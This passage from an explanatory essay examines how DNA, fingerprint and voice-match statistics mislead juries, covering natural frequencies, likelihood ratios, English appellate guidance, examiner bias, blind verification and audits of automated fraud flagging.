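Suppose the detective had also checked Hale's telephone records, found no call to the bank, and left this out of his report. If the real caller would use somebody else's phone 70 percent of the time, the finding reduces the 200 callers to 140, while the number of innocent people stays at 25. The probability drops to 85 percent. The omission was wrong, but it did not change the probability much.

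It would matter much more if the police had not decided in advance what to look for. Suppose they had a list of 20 places and times with some connection to the fraud, and would have treated a purchase at any of them as suspicious. An innocent person with a 1 in 200 chance of matching each one has a 9.5 percent chance of matching at least one. Even if the real caller were certain to match, the probability that Hale was the caller would be only 46 percent.

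### Counting people

The calculation about Hale uses natural frequencies, which are probabilities restated as counts of people. The counts have to come from one population so that the reader can add the 400 callers to the 5,000 innocent people. The figure of 1 in 100,000 does not allow this calculation on its own, because it leaves out how many people the police searched.

*Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence* (Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 2003) tested whether lawyers reason better about a match when the expert's figures are given as counts rather than probabilities. In Germany, 127 advanced law students and 27 legal professionals each read two realistic files on rape cases with a DNA match. In one case, the victim had identified the defendant before the DNA test. In the other, a database search had found him. Each participant read one file with probabilities and the other with counts.

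The article gives an example of each version, both starting with 10 million men who fit the rapist's description. In the probability version, a randomly chosen man has a 0.0001 percent chance of having the DNA profile, and a man without it has a 0.001 percent chance of a false match. In the count version, about 10 of the men have the profile, and about 100 of the others would match by mistake. Either way, about 110 men would match and one of them is the source, so without other evidence, a man who matches has slightly less than a 1 percent chance of being the source.

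The table gives the results from an earlier account of the experiment, Hoffrage, Lindsey and colleagues (2000), in *Communicating Statistical Information*.

| | Figures as probabilities | Figures as counts |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals who found the right probability that the defendant was the source | 13% | 68% |
| Students who did | Under 1% | 44% |
| Professionals who voted guilty | 45% | 32% |
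| Students who voted guilty | 55% | 33% |

When the figures were given as probabilities, 50 to 60 percent of the answers subtracted the profile's frequency from 100 percent, which is the prosecutor's fallacy. Most of the others repeated a number from the testimony. The participants made these errors despite spending an average of over an hour and a half on the task, and offering money for correct answers made no difference.

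Kaye, who edited the journal that published Lindsey and colleagues, pointed out in a preface that the group given the count version had somewhat more help. That version gave the numbers of true and false matches, so the participants only had to divide. The experiment therefore did not show whether writing 0.0001 percent as "1 in a million" would help by itself.

Kaye's point limits what an expert can achieve by rewording a single figure, but it is not an argument against counting. It suggests that somebody should do most of the calculation before the jury sees it, but that person has to choose a population. With 10 million possible men, about 100 would match by mistake, but with 100,000, only one would. This choice sets the prior odds, and the prosecution and the defence may well disagree about them.

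Counts have helped in other experiments too, but less than the German results might suggest. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) cite a meta-analysis in which 4 percent of people solved such problems when the figures were given as probabilities and 24 percent when they were given as natural frequencies. In their own experiment, many people turned the counts back into probabilities and then got stuck. Weber and colleagues suggest that this habit comes from school, where pupils learn to solve such problems with probability formulas.

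Wording can also push jurors towards the opposite error. Jonathan Koehler gave mock jurors DNA statistics in two forms. When the wording stressed the defendant's own chance of matching by coincidence, 56 percent of them thought he was 99 percent likely to be the source, Times Higher Education reports. When it stressed how many other people would match, only 10 percent did. Lindsey and colleagues note that over a third of the mock jurors who read that "one in one thousand people in Houston" would also match were 99 percent sure that the suspect was *not* the source. A match with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 cannot be a reason to think someone innocent, so these jurors went further than the defence attorney's fallacy.

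### What English judges tell juries

English courts have recommended a form of counting since 1996, when the Court of Appeal suggested in *Regina v Doheny, Adams* what a judge might tell a jury about a DNA match. The judge would say that, if the jurors accept the scientific evidence, probably only four or five men in the area could have left the semen stain, and the defendant is one of them. The jurors must then decide, on all the evidence, whether they are sure that he left it or whether one of the others might have.

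This formula is good because it makes the fallacy hard to commit. A juror who hears that four or five men match can see that the DNA alone gives the defendant a 20 or 25 percent chance of being the source, and that other evidence has to single him out. The court thought that a fairly slight independent link to the crime might be enough. Some cases have no such link. In Lashley, which reached the same court in 2000, the only evidence was DNA on a cigarette, and seven to ten men in the United Kingdom would have had the profile. On that evidence, Lashley had a 10 to 14 percent chance of being the source.

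The formula's result depends on the area the judge names, since a profile that four men share in Manchester will belong to many more in the whole country. The formula also assumes that the laboratory made no mistake and that the defendant has no brother who might have left the stain. Recommending the formula did not end the fallacy. In 2003 the Privy Council, Jamaica's final court of appeal, found that the judge in Michael Pringle's trial there had committed it.

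The formula cannot be applied to some DNA evidence, because experts cannot calculate a match probability for every mixed or partial sample. In *R v Dlugosz* (2013), the Court of Appeal rejected the defendants' argument that an expert should not give an opinion on the significance of DNA findings without such a number. Jurors in such a case hear an opinion on the strength of the evidence but cannot work out how many other people might match, so it is even more important that they know whether a search picked out the defendant and what other evidence there is.

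### Likelihood ratios in testimony

As another remedy, Cuellar proposes that experts report only the likelihood ratio. She argues that an expert who gives the probability that the defendant is the source goes beyond forensic science, because that probability depends on the other evidence in the case. Under her proposal, experts would also explain that jurors should combine the ratio with their own prior odds, and show how much the conclusion depends on any number the expert had to guess.

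Jurors misread likelihood ratios too, although the logic behind them is sound and many forensic and statistical bodies recommend them. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 papers on how people understand these ratios. Several of the experiments measured what people believed before and after hearing the ratio. Dividing a person's odds afterwards by their odds before gives the effective likelihood ratio, the weight that person actually gave the evidence.

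People nearly always gave the evidence too little weight. When experimenters presented a likelihood ratio of 1 million, the median effective ratio was often below 10. People also had trouble telling large ratios apart. In one experiment, their average answers were about the same for ratios of 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Some took "weak support" for the prosecution as a reason to favour the defence. None of the ways experts presented the ratio (numbers, random match probabilities or verbal descriptions) was consistently better than the others.

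Some of this caution may be reasonable. A juror who thinks a laboratory reports a false match 1 time in 10 should use a likelihood ratio of about 10, however rare the profile is. Few laboratories can be that bad at DNA testing, but jurors may not know this, and their doubts could be justified for less reliable methods.

Explaining the likelihood ratio does not seem to help much. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed people videos of expert testimony about a recorded voice. The expert gave a likelihood ratio of 30 or 3,000 and, in some versions, explained what it meant. According to Morrison and colleagues, 7 of 232 people who heard the explanation updated their beliefs by exactly the right amount, compared with 2 of 272 who did not hear it. These numbers leave out people who started with even odds, because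 for them Bayes' rule and the prosecutor's fallacy give the same answer. The explanation did not make the prosecutor's fallacy any less common.

In most of the experiments that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, jurors were not close to exactly the right amount, though that is a strict standard. More encouragingly, the choice of format may matter less in a real trial. *Current state*, a review of research on how DNA moves between people and objects, describes an experiment by Bali and Martire in which people read a whole expert report rather than an extract. The form of the conclusion did not significantly affect their assessments. Since a simpler form brought no measurable benefit, this is a reason to choose the most accurate one.

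### Who chooses the prior odds?

A likelihood ratio is of little use without prior odds, and English judges have objected to asking jurors to estimate them. In a different Adams case, which the Court of Appeal decided three months before *Doheny*, the defendant's DNA matched a rapist's, but he did not fit the victim's description and she had not picked him out. The defence had invited the jury to combine this evidence using Bayes' rule. Rose, Hidden and Buxton (1996), in *Regina v Adams*, replied that jurors would disagree about how convincing each piece of evidence was, and could settle on a single number only by averaging, which might reflect nobody's view.

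This is a good objection to making twelve people agree on one set of numbers. But jurors who never mention a number also disagree about how convincing the evidence is, and they still have to reach a verdict. An expert could avoid the problem with a table like the one for John Puckett, which showed how the probability changed with the number of men who might have been the killer. Each juror could then see what a match would mean given their own view of the other evidence, without any averaging. The prosecution and defence would have to argue openly about how many men could realistically have been the killer, whereas a jury that hears only "1 in 1.1 million" may assume a number without noticing.

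For fingerprints, the problem comes earlier, because few examiners report probabilities at all. Many are sceptical of or hostile to statistical methods, and courts rarely demand that they change. In *First impressions matter*, Cole and Sola (2025) accept both explanations but also found practical obstacles when they interviewed experts. Britain's Forensic Science Service had developed a statistical model for fingerprints and was marketing it by the early 2000s, but it later closed, and an intellectual property dispute prevented the developers from selling the model themselves. Researchers in Lausanne gave away another model, but many examiners found it too hard to use. A US military laboratory then produced a simpler program, FRStat, offered it free to anyone who asked, and testified about its results in court.

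Examiners also reasonably worry that jurors will misunderstand the numbers, and the experiments on likelihood ratios suggest they will. But an examiner who just declares an identification leaves the jury to assume it is certain, and the Mayfield case showed how wrong that assumption can be. Until examiners have a program they trust, they could at least report how often people in their field wrongly identify look-alikes.

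### Blind checks

Better wording cannot correct a biased comparison. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, shows how much damage a small bias can do. He fitted a model to data from a large study of fingerprint examiners. In the model, an examiner declares an identification if two prints look similar enough to pass a threshold. Pairs from the same finger usually look more similar than pairs from different fingers, but the two groups overlap.

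| Threshold for an identification, in standard deviations above the average pair from different fingers | Likelihood ratio of an identification |
|---|---|
| 2.97 (fitted to the study) | about 500 |
| 2.75 | about 250 |
| 2 | 39 |

An examiner who learns that a suspect has confessed may lower the threshold for declaring a match without noticing. If such suspects are usually guilty, this could make the examiner right more often. But the jury will hear about the confession separately, and will count it twice if it has also influenced the fingerprint result. If jurors treat the identification as multiplying the odds of guilt by 500 when it should multiply them by 39, they will overstate those odds about thirteenfold. Thompson adds that other experiments have found that such irrelevant information can affect examiners' decisions. His own figures come from a model, not from comparing laboratories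 that withhold this information from examiners with laboratories that don't.

In blind verification, a second examiner compares the prints without knowing what the first one concluded. For this to work, the laboratory must also send the second examiner some pairs that the first examiner excluded or found inconclusive. If it sends only identifications, the second examiner will know what answer to expect. Even perfect blinding would not have changed how closely Mayfield's fingerprint resembled the print from Madrid.

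A laboratory can also hide the computer's scores from the examiner and show the candidates in random order. The score measures some of the same similarities the examiner will judge, so an examiner who is swayed by both counts those similarities twice. The usual objection is that a high score is real evidence and that an examiner who ignores it will make more mistakes. It is better to record the examiner's conclusion first and then reveal the score, so that the score is not lost. This takes longer, because the examiner can no longer start with the top-ranked candidate and stop there.

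### Planted non-matches and audits

A laboratory can measure how often its examiners are wrong by planting known non-matches among real cases without telling the examiners which they are. Blinding reduces bias but does not provide this measurement. Police line-ups already include fillers, people known not to be the culprit, so a witness who picks one is clearly mistaken. A fingerprint examiner could likewise receive the suspect's print along with five similar prints from people who cannot have left the trace. The planted prints should come from a search, because examiners rarely make mistakes with prints chosen at random.

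Planting close non-matches is good at exposing high error rates. If an examiner wrongly accepts 20 percent of them, planting 14 gives a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake. Proving that errors are rare is much harder. A laboratory would have to plant about 1,500 non-matches and see no mistakes to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 0.2 percent. Small laboratories could pool their results, though the average might hide one careless examiner.

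For systems that flag people automatically, the simplest test is to investigate a random sample of the flags. Michigan's unemployment agency reversed 85 percent of the fraud findings that its computer had made alone, but only after it had penalised tens of thousands of people. A proper review of 100 of those findings, chosen at random in the first few months, would have estimated the error rate to within about 7 percentage points if the same share had been wrong. The sample has to be random because people who appeal are not typical of everyone the system flags.

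The reviewers also need information that the system did not use. Michigan's staff followed the same rules as the computer, so an audit by them would have confirmed most of its mistakes. A useful audit would have required calling claimants and asking employers for weekly wage records.

Checking a sample of flagged people gives the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, without guessing the base rate or the false positive rate. In Hale's case, the police could take 100 people whom the voice software had flagged in past searches and use other evidence to find out how many had made the calls. If only about seven had, a match could not reasonably be treated as an identification. The sample would not show how many callers the software had missed, but the police could measure that by testing the software on new recordings of people they knew to be on file.
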